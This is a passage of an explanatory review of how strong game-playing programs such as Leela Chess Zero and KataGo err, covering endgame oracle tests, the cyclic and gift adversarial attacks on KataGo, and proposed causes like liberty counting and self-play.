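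*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) tested Stockfish, which has a smaller network and a different search, as well as Leela, on one percent of the positions in six five-piece endings. Without search, Stockfish's network chose a move that gave up the win in 1.47 percent of won positions and the draw in 1.67 percent of drawn positions, compared with 1.32 and 1.07 percent for Leela's network. A search of 400 positions sharply reduced both programs' mistakes in the four sets of positions where the researchers tried it.

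One of their results resembles a blind spot. With a queen and rook against a lone pawn, the pawn was under attack in 87 percent of the won positions that Stockfish's network misplayed, compared with 57.5 percent of those it played correctly. The feature is easy to describe, and Leela did not show the same pattern. But Stockfish's network misplayed only about 0.4 percent of the positions with an attacked pawn, so it did not generally misjudge them.

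Haque's master's thesis, *On the Road to Perfection* (2021), also extended the Leela tests to five pieces. Husna and Müller write about this work in *Analysing KataGo* (2025) that some difficult five-piece endings are far beyond even the strongest network with deep search.

In real games, programs can look these endings up in a tablebase. Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) describes problems with an early version of this feature. Leela would give away material in a seven-piece position that it rated 99 percent won to reach a six-piece position that the tablebase listed as a certain win.

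### Go endings

Go has no tablebases, but an exact solver exists for endings in which secure stones divide the board into independent regions. It analyses each region separately and combines the answers. Husna and Müller used it to test KataGo on 22 composed problems in which White, to move, can win by half a point. KataGo's strong network chose a winning move in 58 percent of trials without search and in 74 percent with a search of 100 visits. On 126 easier positions, which the solver produced by playing reworked versions of some problems to the end, the rates were 94 and 98 percent.

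Husna and Müller also had KataGo play White against the solver from these easier positions. KataGo kept the win in 90.8 percent of the games. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a talk on the same research by Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024), gives the tally as 109 wins and 11 losses. When the solver played White, it won all 120 games. The paper gives KataGo's search as 500 visits per move, but the talk gives it as 100.

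Longer searches did not always help. On the harder problems, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell as the search grew to 102,400 visits. One problem has only one winning move, which KataGo had not found after 200,000 visits. It gave White about a 32 percent chance of winning when the true figure was 100, so it favoured the wrong side, though not confidently.

Husna and Müller found that KataGo often went wrong in endings with several long corridors of similar value, where it tended to choose a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move. This is evidence of a systematic error, although the set of problems was small and the differences in value were usually very small. In ordinary games, such an error matters only when the score is extremely close.

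### Games solved after programs had mastered them

When researchers solve a game, they can check the play of programs considered strong. Romein and Bal did this for Awari, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. Husna and Müller report that the two leading programs, Marvin and Softwari, chose a correct move in only 82 and 87 percent of cases, though people had thought them almost perfect.

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. Their program Chinook had already been world champion, and Plaat attributes much of its strength to a database of endings with up to eight pieces. Chinook judged positions in that database exactly. The 2007 proof is only a weak solution, so it cannot be used to count how often Chinook misjudged other positions.

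The evidence from Othello is more detailed. For his proof, Takizawa had Edax, one of the strongest Othello programs, evaluate nearly three million early positions for ten seconds each, and for longer where the result looked close. He then chose 2,587 predictions that would together prove a draw if they were all true, and all of them were. The sample was not random, because Takizawa wanted a small set that would complete the proof, and where evaluations were equal he favoured positions common in recorded games.

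Edax may have been less reliable elsewhere. Some positions that it evaluated as one-sided took unexpectedly long to solve. Takizawa suggests that its evaluation function, used without search, makes large and systematic errors in positions that rarely arise in real games. He inferred this from computing times, without counting the wrong evaluations.

### The 9×9 Go books

Go on a 9×9 board is too large to have a published solution, but small enough for KataGo to explore its openings in great depth. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) compares the 2024 edition of KataGo's evaluations with a new one that covers millions of positions and has about 70 percent more data.

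Most of the openings that the older books rated as draws remained draws, and the win rates of many inferior moves shifted closer to 0 or 100 percent. The large swings were mostly in moves that had looked nearly as good as the best move but had a win rate a few percent lower or a suspicious score estimate. One move instead improved, from apparently losing to a fragile draw. Some evaluations reversed completely, but only deep in the books. According to the announcement, the new edition is not known to have refuted any major opening.

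This stability is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the evaluations match the true values. KataGo supplied the evaluations for both editions, so an error it makes throughout a line could appear in both. The announcement describes one of the older evaluations as "far-from-solved".

### How far the results carry

The Nim results are the hardest to extend to chess and Go. Zhou and Riis note that in those games part of the board usually gives some information about the result, so networks can learn from partial patterns. Parity can still mislead a strong chess network, but it did so only briefly in a position they examined that was built to imitate a small game of Nim. Leela's policy network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4 percent, but its value network identified the winning move, and the search corrected the choice within a few steps.

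The tests of Leela and KataGo show that programs people actually use make mistakes, but the error rates are less informative. The tablebase tests include every legal position of a given type, most of which would never occur in a sensible game, and the Go problems were composed to be difficult. Both tests also gave the programs much less search than they would have in a serious match.

Endings also differ from the rest of the game. Haque and colleagues note that chess becomes simpler as pieces leave the board, whereas Go does not simplify in the same way. Leela's mistakes became more common as the number of pieces rose from three to five, so the rate might be higher still with a full board. But networks train on far more ordinary middlegame positions than odd endings, which should make them more reliable in the middlegame. No oracle covers the middlegame of either game, so nobody can measure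 which effect is larger.

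## How can a weak player beat the strongest Go program?

Researchers can expose a Go program's mid-game errors without an oracle by finding an opponent that wins because of them. Wang and colleagues knew that odd positions could confuse KataGo, so they built one by hand in which Black wins by following a simple rule. If White plays into the gap between two of Black's groups, Black connects them. Otherwise, Black connects any other pair. Once all the groups are joined, Black can capture a large white group. When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40 percent of the games.

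A composed position proves little about real games, because it might never arise in play against KataGo. A more serious attack has to start from the empty board and reach a bad position by legal moves while KataGo plays to win. The researchers trained a program to do this. They called it the adversary and KataGo, its fixed opponent, the victim.

### Training against a frozen opponent

The victim was the strongest KataGo network of the time, and its weights did not change during the attack. The adversary could submit any position to this network and read its outputs, but could not see its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

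The researchers trained the adversary in games against KataGo instead of through self-play, which would have produced another good Go player. The adversary learned only from its own turns because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

They also changed the tree search so that it chooses the adversary's moves in the usual way but draws the victim's moves from KataGo's own policy network. The search therefore estimates how a move will do against KataGo, which can differ greatly from how it would do against a perfect opponent. In the invented game with moves A and B, B is the best move against a perfect opponent because it is worth +1, while White can answer A with a2, worth −3. But if a particular opponent answers A with a1 nine times out of ten, A earns an average of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−3) = +7.8 against that opponent.

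This model of the victim is a simplification, because the real KataGo searches before it moves and the simulated one does not. The researchers also wrote a version that runs KataGo's whole search at each of its simulated turns, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, a single move could take about 2.5 million network evaluations. The researchers used the version without the victim's search for training and for most of the matches.

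The adversary's network started from random weights and at first lost almost every game, which made it hard to learn how to win. KataGo's training method helped because it also makes the network predict things other than the winner, such as who will own each point of the board, and the network can learn these from lost games. The researchers also used a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. For the main attack, the adversary began against an early KataGo network without search and moved to the next opponent whenever it won more than half its games. After it reached the strongest network, the researchers gradually increased the victim's search to 131,072 visits per move and raised the required win rate to 75 percent.

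Training KataGo for longer would also produce a program that beats the current version, so it matters how much computation the attack took. The main adversary was trained for about 2,223 days of computation on a V100, a graphics processor used in data centres. The researchers estimate that KataGo took at least 15,881 days, so the attack used at most 14 percent as much computation. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6 percent of KataGo's computation, won 94 percent of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary's network is also much smaller and takes about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position.

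### The pass attack

The researchers' first successful adversary trained for only 20 V100 GPU-days. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. *Pass attack*, a page from FAR AI, the non-profit where several of the researchers worked, describes the method. The adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, and scatters a few weak stones there. KataGo passes before capturing them, the adversary also passes, and the game ends.

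Under the computer rules used, the adversary gets points for its corner. KataGo gets almost none for the empty points in its much larger area, because they also border the adversary's stray stones. KataGo could easily have captured those stones if it had kept playing. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but it lost by 86. The adversary's own value network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a network can judge these positions.

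Timbers and colleagues had found the same kind of mistake in their AlphaZero copy. Some Go players objected that KataGo's mistake was not a real weakness, since two humans would have awarded the game to KataGo. Gleave, McLean and colleagues replied in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) that the games used the rules KataGo had been trained on most often, and that human rules hid the flaw largely by luck. KataGo has optional settings that make it pass more like people do, but the researchers had switched them off.

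A little search was enough to stop the pass attack. When the adversary fully simulated the victim's search, it won 88 percent of games against KataGo with 8 visits per move, but only 8 percent with 16 visits, and it could not beat KataGo with 32 or more. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a 2022 workshop paper by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, had made a stronger claim, reporting a win rate above 80 percent against a KataGo with enough search to be "near-superhuman". The researchers later repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches, and they base their claim to have beaten a superhuman program on a different attack.

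To find it, they patched KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside territory that was already completely safe. The pass adversary then lost every game. The patched KataGo was slightly weaker, winning 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version when both used 2,048 visits. The patch also created a new flaw, because Go has standoffs in which whoever plays first loses stones, and the patched program could not pass to avoid playing first. One adversary learned to win by setting up such standoffs, so it was important to test later attacks on the unpatched KataGo as well.

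### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, studied games from different stages of this training to see how the adversary's strategy developed. Early on, it beat weak opponents, but he could find no pattern in how it won. After about 220 million training steps, it lured KataGo into building a large group with few liberties and surrounded that group with distractions, such as single stones that KataGo could capture. By about 270 million steps, it had mostly settled on targeting a cyclic group, a connected chain of stones that closes into a large ring. KataGo evaluates these rings as almost impossible to capture, and the adversary surrounds and captures them. Towards 500 million steps, it learned to set traps that take more moves to close and are therefore harder for KataGo's search to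 detect.

The finished adversary, playing with 600 visits per move, had these results:

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Patched | no search | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) |
| Unpatched | no search | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 36 of 50 (72%) |

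The adversary did at least as well against the unpatched program, so its success does not depend on a flaw in the patch. By the researchers' estimate, KataGo is already superhuman with 128 visits per move. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The result at that level comes from only 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 83 percent, but even the lower figure would be extraordinary for an opponent this weak. (Whether more search or more training can remove the weakness is a separate question.)

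Strange play alone does not explain the wins. Simple scripted strategies, including random moves, moves along the edge and mirroring KataGo's moves, almost never beat the patched KataGo, even when it played without search. The ring needs space, and the adversary won only on boards of 12×12 or larger.

The attack did not work well against a much earlier KataGo network, which was far weaker in ordinary games. Pelrine's explanation, which concerned an early form of the attack, is that this network plays many unnecessary defensive moves when ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of them happen to save the threatened group. A stronger program wastes fewer moves on defence, which helps it against normal opponents but leaves the group exposed if the program has misjudged the danger.

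Pelrine also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten, the adversary had built a ring or something very close to one. In four, it could have captured the ring but gave KataGo time to save it, sometimes because the adversary's search assumed that KataGo would play without looking ahead and so would not respond to the threat. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, often with moves it might have played anyway to protect its lead.

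### How one game goes

FAR AI's *Game analysis* describes a game between a late but unfinished version of the adversary, playing White, and the patched KataGo, playing Black with 1,600 visits per move. White opens poorly. By move 9, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 90 percent, and a strong human would also prefer Black's position.

At move 20, White starts a small, square group in one quarter of the board that is dead by normal standards. Elsewhere White plays near the edges, which leaves KataGo, playing Black, in control of the centre. The researchers suspect this also makes KataGo more willing to ignore White's later moves there. At move 74, White begins to use its supposedly dead stones to surround Black's stones in the top left. Over more than a hundred moves, those black stones link up into a ring while White closes in around them.

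Until White played move 189, KataGo, playing Black, could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Pelrine judges that someone who had played Go for a few months might have found a saving move, but KataGo played elsewhere. After move 189, Black could no longer save the ring, and White won by 83.5 points.

KataGo's confidence is right about who is winning for part of such a game. In Pelrine's judgement, Black was winning before move 189 if both sides played well from there, so a high evaluation was right about the game-theoretic value. It was a bad forecast of the result, because KataGo was not going to make the saving move. An evaluation in Black's favour became wrong about who was winning only after the last chance to save the ring had passed. In a sample of 25 of the adversary's wins, the fastest capture came about six moves after that point on average.

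Wang and colleagues report that KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate then changes abruptly, often just one move before the capture, and sometimes it swings several times. In another game on the same page, KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and was in a ko fight, in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone. Its estimate was 91 percent at move 248, below 1 percent at move 250 and above 99 percent at move 254. It fell below 1 percent at move 266, returned to 99 percent at move 268 and fell again at move 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move. The adversary's estimates changed far more slowly and were less extreme.

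### Beating programs by hand

Pelrine learned the attack from the adversary's game records and carried it out himself. FAR AI's *Human games* reports that he had no computer help while playing. He beat KataGo with 100,000 visits per move, using a newer network than the one the adversary had trained against. He also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a custom version of KataGo that was the strongest program then available on KGS, an online Go server. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* presents this result simply as a win over KataGo. In the game he lost, Pelrine captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

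He even won after giving JBXKata005 nine handicap stones. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone, human or machine.

His method was to place a small group where KataGo would surround it, then surround that ring of KataGo's stones and make its capture certain before KataGo reacted. Meanwhile, he needed enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game. KataGo can be very slow to react. In one of the games against JBXKata005, the ring still had several liberties at move 189 but could no longer avoid capture. The program did not resign until move 237, after it had lost the stones.

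A person who can adapt the plan to new positions has learned something more general than one winning sequence, which is good evidence that KataGo's errors are systematic. The errors recur across many games, share a feature that is easy to describe, and lead to losses when an opponent deliberately creates that feature. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it for analysis, but the researchers know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Large rings are rare in ordinary play, so people had little chance to discover it.

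### Other programs

The researchers also tested the adversary, without retraining it, against two other strong programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent). These rates are low, but a weaker version of ELF OpenGo had won all 20 games it played against four of the world's top 30 professionals. In the discussion below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 essay about the attack, one of the researchers calculated that a player who won 3.5 percent of games against the world's top-ranked human would belong in the world's top 250.

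The test also put the adversary at a disadvantage, because its search predicted KataGo's replies even when it was playing a different program. Pelrine did better by hand, beating Leela Zero when it used 100,000 visits per move and winning six of nine games when it used 4,096. Gleave and colleagues report that other players have since used the attack to beat the programs Sai and Fine Art.

David Wu, who created KataGo, reported in the same discussion that he had tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with rings, and that all three badly misjudged them, much as KataGo did. The low win rates against the other programs therefore probably reflect an attack tailored to KataGo more than any immunity in those programs. All these programs learned in broadly the same way as AlphaZero, so their agreement on an evaluation doesn't independently confirm it.

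In separate work, Timbers and colleagues used a different attack against a copy of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that the attacker won 90 percent of its games when the copy played without search and 65 percent when it had 800 simulations per move. The copy's strength is less clear because it never played a human or KataGo. Wang and colleagues compared it indirectly with other programs and with the professional Lee Sedol, and their estimates range from around the world's top 300 to slightly above the best human.

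Timbers and colleagues also tested their method on two small bluffing games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, where they could calculate the best possible attack exactly. Their trained attackers achieved between 86 and nearly 100 percent of the available gain. In a larger poker game, they achieved only 69 percent against a player who always calls. A trained attacker can come close to the best possible result, but it can also miss much of a victim's weakness.

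### A loop of winners

The adversary that beats KataGo is a bad Go player. Tony Wang, a novice on the research team, beat it by 36.5 points with one colour and 65.5 with the other. The researchers also let the public play against it on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, the server ranked it around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. (The adversary's search treated these people as if they were KataGo, but the researchers doubt that a more accurate model would have helped much.)

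The results form a loop. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Such results are non-transitive, meaning that A can usually beat B and B can usually beat C without A usually beating C. Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example.

Ordinary rating systems cannot represent a loop like this. In the Elo system, which gives each player a single number, the probability that player A beats player B is

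1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. The researchers estimate that KataGo with 512 visits per move would have a rating of about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top human at the time. Winning 97.3 percent of games corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, so on its results against KataGo alone, the adversary would deserve a rating above 5,100. Against people, it performs like a beginner.

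The researchers estimated KataGo's own rating through a chain of matches between programs, so the estimate assumes that results are transitive. The programs in that chain were trained to play well against copies of themselves, and the chain's link to human players is ELF OpenGo's 20 wins. But the assumption is much safer for ordinary opponents like these than for an adversary built to exploit one program.

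Strong opponents can fail to exploit a large weakness. In the Leduc poker tests of Timbers and colleagues, a program designed to approximate unexploitable play won an average of 0.72 points per game from a weak program, while the best possible opponent would have won about 2.4. The stronger program was playing soundly against everyone, so it did not take full advantage of this opponent's mistakes. Similarly, KataGo trained against copies of itself, and nothing in that training specifically encouraged them to build rings.

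Wang and colleagues see their result as a challenge to Czarnecki and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that real games such as Go become more transitive as players become more skilled. If so, loops might be common among beginners or early in a program's training, but the more skilled player should usually win when one side is as strong as KataGo. The adversary is a clear exception, which shows that a program can be very strong in ordinary play and still lose to a weaker player.

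Ratings may still be a good guide to matches between strong players who are trying to play well in general. KataGo still beats nearly everyone who does not know the trick, and the loop includes a beginner-level program trained only to beat KataGo. Ratings do not predict the result when one side has been optimised to beat the other.

### Does KataGo still count as superhuman?

The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program cannot be superhuman if strong amateurs reliably beat it. It notes that KataGo reaches positions that a weak player could easily win, and then loses them. On this view, the match score decides whether a program is superhuman, regardless of where the winner's knowledge came from.

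One commenter found this misleading because people had not discovered the strategy by themselves. A program had found it using a large amount of computation, including repeated access to KataGo. The author replied by comparing this to beating Magnus Carlsen, the leading chess player of his generation. If a challenger used a computer to find a flaw in one of Carlsen's favourite openings, memorised it and won, the challenger would still have beaten Carlsen. The author considered the computer's help ordinary preparation.

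The commenter answered that the comparison fails if the challenger can query a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times and train a program on the answers, because at some point it becomes doubtful who is beating him. The author agreed that there was a limit, but proposed a different one. If the computer found a few bizarre moves that made Carlsen play at random, memorising them would not count as beating him at chess. Using a strategy that a person must understand and adapt during the game would count, and Pelrine's wins were of this kind.

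Another commenter suggested that Carlsen might have his own answer ready for the prepared opening. A human who lost several games to the same trick would start looking for a defence, but the version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked could not learn between games. This makes the contest less like a match between two players who can both prepare, although people normally use a published program without further training.

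The author did not think a generally weak player could exploit Carlsen the way the adversary exploits KataGo. This is probably right, but nobody has tested a human under comparable conditions, because no one can play a million training games against an unchanging copy of a grandmaster.

In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Adam Gleave, who managed the project, says that his team has started to use the phrase "typically superhuman". Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Despite the attack, KataGo is still superhuman if the word means beating the best humans in ordinary games. But a player who needs to know whether a particular group is safe cannot rely on KataGo's overall strength, because it can misjudge a ring that a beginner would know to defend.

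## Why do self-play programs misjudge these positions?

A player captures a large ring of stones like any other group, by filling its liberties. KataGo had not learned this after years of self-play, although a novice can learn it in minutes. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested in the discussion below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that the network counts liberties by a method that fails on rings, and that rings are too rare in training for it to learn a better one.

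### Counting liberties along a chain

KataGo's convolutional network processes the board through many layers in sequence, and in each layer the calculation for a point draws mainly on the points right next to it. Information from the far end of a group must therefore pass through many layers to reach that point, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

To judge whether a group is in danger, the network needs to know roughly how many liberties the group has. Wu guesses that the network adds them up by passing messages along the chain of stones. Each stone's message to the next is its own liberties plus the total from the stones behind it. Take a line of four stones with 1, 0, 2 and 1 liberties, none of them shared. Going right, the messages are 1, then 1 + 0 = 1, then 1 + 2 = 3. At the last stone, the network adds the stone's own liberty to the 3 and gets 4, which is correct. The messages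 going left give the first stone the same total. This works for any group that branches like a tree, because each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route.

In a ring, a message about a liberty can reach a stone from both directions and can keep circling. Suppose Black has a square ring of 20 stones, six to a side, with one liberty on each side, spaced five stones apart. The table shows the running count at a stone next to one of these liberties. In the last column, one corner stone is white instead, so the remaining 19 black stones form an open line with the same four liberties.

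| Rounds of messages | Count in the closed ring | Count in the broken ring |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 20 | 9 | 4 |
| 40 | 17 | 4 |

A ring with four liberties would therefore look extremely safe. This example is hypothetical, but the network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of layers, enough for information to travel all the way around a ring this size. The network should judge small rings correctly, such as the stones around a one-point eye, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings appear constantly in training.

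A correct method would have to track which liberties it had already counted, which takes more of the network's capacity. Wu points out that programmers make the same mistake when they forget to mark visited points in code that explores a group, so the code works on tree-shaped groups but fails on groups that contain loops.

A wrong liberty count is unlikely to be KataGo's whole error. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) lists the network's inputs, which include marks on stones with one, two or three liberties, so the network only has to count when a group has four or more. But KataGo often rates a ring as safe until one move before its capture, when the inputs already show that it is nearly out of liberties.

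In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says he added simple ways for KataGo's network to combine information from the whole board within one layer. This helps it account for who is ahead, for example. But a summary of the whole board does not by itself show which liberties belong to which group.

### What happens when the ring is broken

Wu's best evidence came from editing positions. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, KataGo's misjudgement disappeared. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were mostly outside it or shared with the group inside. He was responding to the essay's doubts about the theory, which were based on KataGo's ability to solve simpler problems involving interior liberties.

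Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled version of this test, using pairs of positions that differed in the colour of one or two stones or in the position of one stone, moved a single space. In one pair, the change broke the ring but left the score, liberty counts, safety of every group and best next moves the same. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently.

The researchers then compared the network's internal values for the two boards. Each layer has 256 channels, which are grids of numbers the size of the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board, and no earlier layer had a comparable difference. Moving another stone when the ring was already broken had no such effect. A later KataGo network, trained partly on ring positions, differed from the older one in the same channels.

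These tests are strong evidence that the closed ring itself causes the misjudgement. They don't show which calculation goes wrong, and the researchers caution that the error may begin before layer 26. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* traced Leela Zero's judgement of ladders, a tactic described below, to a very small set of the network's components. It also proposes looking for a liberty-counting mechanism that would explain why the attack on rings works. Wu said he was more than 70 percent confident that his account was broadly right, but nobody has shown the double counting inside the network.

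### Why training did not correct the error

Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. A counting method that fails only on such rings would work in more than 99.9 percent of games, so the network would gain very little by learning a more complicated one.

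At that rate, a million self-play games would contain fewer than a thousand examples, and these would differ in whether the ring has an eye, whether the group inside it is alive, and how many liberties the surrounding groups have. The network could learn to judge one combination correctly and still misjudge the others.

Self-play can also hide the error. If both copies of the program rate a ring as safe, the copy that could capture it may not try, so the ring survives and its owner wins. Training then pushes the value network further towards rating such rings as safe.

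There is some direct evidence that rarity matters. Once a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play training games started from positions with rings, its evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. Wu concluded that rings must have been much rarer in the earlier games. The change supports his point about the data more than his point about counting, since extra examples could help with almost any flaw.

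In the interview with Go Magic, Wu is more cautious about the cause, saying that people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake. He describes a different rule that fails on loops. Players often judge an eye to be false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, the stones around such an eye are also connected through the rest of the loop, so two eyes that look false are real and the group lives.

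This rule would make a ring-shaped group look weaker than it is, whereas the attack on KataGo works because the program overestimates the ring's strength. The rule therefore can't explain the attack, but it shows that more than one of the shortcuts that work for ordinary groups can fail on rings.

### A network that can see the whole board

If convolution is the cause, a program with a different kind of network should not have the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* with a vision transformer, whose layers can each combine information from any two points on the board, however far apart. Before the experiment, Wu had said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

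The researchers trained their program only on self-play games. *Vision transformer*, their page about the program, rates it close to the best professionals in strength when it uses 32,768 visits per move. The program also won two of three games against professionals.

The program still misjudged rings, even on 11×11 boards. With 65,536 visits per move, it lost 78 percent of its games to a version of the cyclic adversary trained further against it. The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5 percent of its games when the program used 512 visits. That rate is low, but human amateurs easily beat this adversary.

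Tseng and colleagues show that convolutional networks are not the only ones with this weakness. They conclude that convolution is not the cause, but it might still have caused the weakness in KataGo, or made it worse, while the transformer developed a similar one for a different reason. A transformer can use distant information directly, but it still has to learn which stones form a group and which liberties to count only once. The researchers also leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would avoid the problem.

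Another experiment suggests that the network's design does matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a purely convolutional network with a hybrid that had some transformer layers, both trained on the same million games between strong human amateurs. Each network then played on from positions in 24 recorded games that KataGo had lost to the cyclic adversary, starting after a ring had formed. Over 720 games, the adversary succeeded against the convolutional network 70.4 percent of the time and against the hybrid 23.9 percent.

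The hybrid was far from reliable. Ju and colleagues also had the networks predict who would own the stones at the end, on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. If the right answers are all −1 or +1, always predicting 0, or "undecided", would give an error of exactly 1. The hybrid was less confidently wrong than the convolutional network, but no more accurate than a constant prediction of 0. The adversary had also not trained against the hybrid, so a new attack might do better.

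### Is self-play to blame?

Tseng and colleagues set convolution aside and name self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself has little incentive to try strategies that both copies rate as bad. It may settle into a style in which neither copy builds or attacks large rings.

There are theoretical reasons to suspect self-play. Wang and colleagues note that some idealised forms of it provably converge to play that no opponent can exploit, but that self-play may fail to converge in games where strategies beat each other in a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. A commenter on the 2023 essay imagined how this might happen with a network that cannot recognise rings in general. The program would learn to avoid rings in one corner, the attacker would move to the next corner, and the program would forget the first lesson while learning the second.

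AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, showed no sign of such forgetting during training, which Plaat describes as smooth and free of the oscillations reported in earlier research. The program could still have had blind spots. If every version misjudges rings, the program can keep improving against its older versions without correcting the error.

The networks trained by Ju and colleagues are evidence that self-play is not the only cause. They learned from human games, yet the convolutional one lost to the adversary in most of the ring positions. Some of those losses may be due to weaker play in general, because these networks were much smaller than KataGo's main network. Still, the transformer shows that a program can have this blind spot without convolution, and these networks suggest that it can arise without self-play. A shortage of examples is a more plausible shared cause, since rings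 are rare in both self-play and human games.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues found a different weakness in a KataGo network from December 2023, which had already trained on ring positions. Their adversary won 91 percent of its games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, enough for superhuman play. They call its method the gift attack because KataGo repeatedly offers two stones for no good reason.

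The trick depends on superko, the rule against repeating an earlier board position. The table shows a simplified version on a row of three points, with KataGo as White and the adversary as Black.

| Stage | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | empty | White | empty |
| KataGo adds a stone | White | White | empty |
| The adversary captures both stones | empty | empty | Black |
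| KataGo tries to take the capturing stone | empty | White | empty |

The last row is the same as the first, so if nothing else on the board has changed, superko forbids KataGo's recapture. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary can use its next turn to complete a second eye, which makes a dead group live. Players call this shape "sending two, returning one".

*Positional adversarial training*, the researchers' page on the attack, describes one game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 percent. It first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when doing so was still harmless. After move 263, the adversary had an eye at the top of the board, so offering stones there again would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo did so at move 344, and superko prevented it from recapturing. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it repeated the mistake on the left side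 at move 366 and lost.

Tseng and colleagues find the mistake strange because KataGo trained with superko, and one of the network's inputs marks the moves that superko forbids. But that input only covers the current turn, and the recapture is not yet illegal when KataGo is considering the gift. To avoid the trap, the program has to work out that the recapture will become illegal after its own next move and the adversary's reply.

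Wu again attributes the mistake to rarity, since the details of the superko rule almost never affect the best move. Similar shapes occur fairly often in ordinary games, but the moves come in a different order and the recapture is legal. When Wu changed the superko setting in positions from the attack, the network's predictions stayed the same. His best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as harmless and does so even in the one case where it isn't.

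The gift attack involves no large ring and doesn't require information to travel far across the board, so liberty counting cannot explain it. The danger is only two or three moves away, which makes it easier for search to find, and the attack becomes much less effective when KataGo uses many visits. Kellin Pelrine carried it out by hand against KataGo with one visit per move, but several human attempts failed at 256 and 512 visits.

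### Earlier failures

Programs had trouble with ladders long before anyone attacked KataGo's rings. In a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture a group, the defender has only one way to escape, and the same threat recurs one space further along a diagonal. This continues until the fleeing stones reach friendly stones and escape, or run into the edge or enemy stones and die. The result can depend on a stone in the opposite corner, and xela points out in *How LZ reads out ladders* that reading out a ladder can take about 60 moves.

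Beginners learn ladders early, but ELF OpenGo often mishandled them, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025). Wang and colleagues report that such errors occur even when programs search thousands of positions per move. KataGo avoids them because Wu wrote a separate routine that solves ladders and gives the network the results.

Rarity is a poor explanation for the misjudgment of ladders. Ju and colleagues found 1.66 million ladder patterns in their collection of human games, more than one per game on average. In half of them, the defender escapes. When the researchers tested what the two networks had learned about ladders, they got the right result from the convolutional network's information 59 percent of the time and from the hybrid's 80 percent. Ladders seem to be hard because they require long calculation, which the hybrid's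 transformer layers help with.

Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger is a complicated opening sequence in one corner. Some of its variations require unusual moves to avoid a disadvantage. Wu added many of these to KataGo's training by hand, but the transformer program of Tseng and colleagues had no such additions. When the program first played Ryan Li, a professional, Li began the sequence at move 8, and the program made several mistakes, fell behind and lost. It won the rematch, in which Li agreed to avoid the sequence. Two games are weak evidence, but the result fits a known weakness of other programs.

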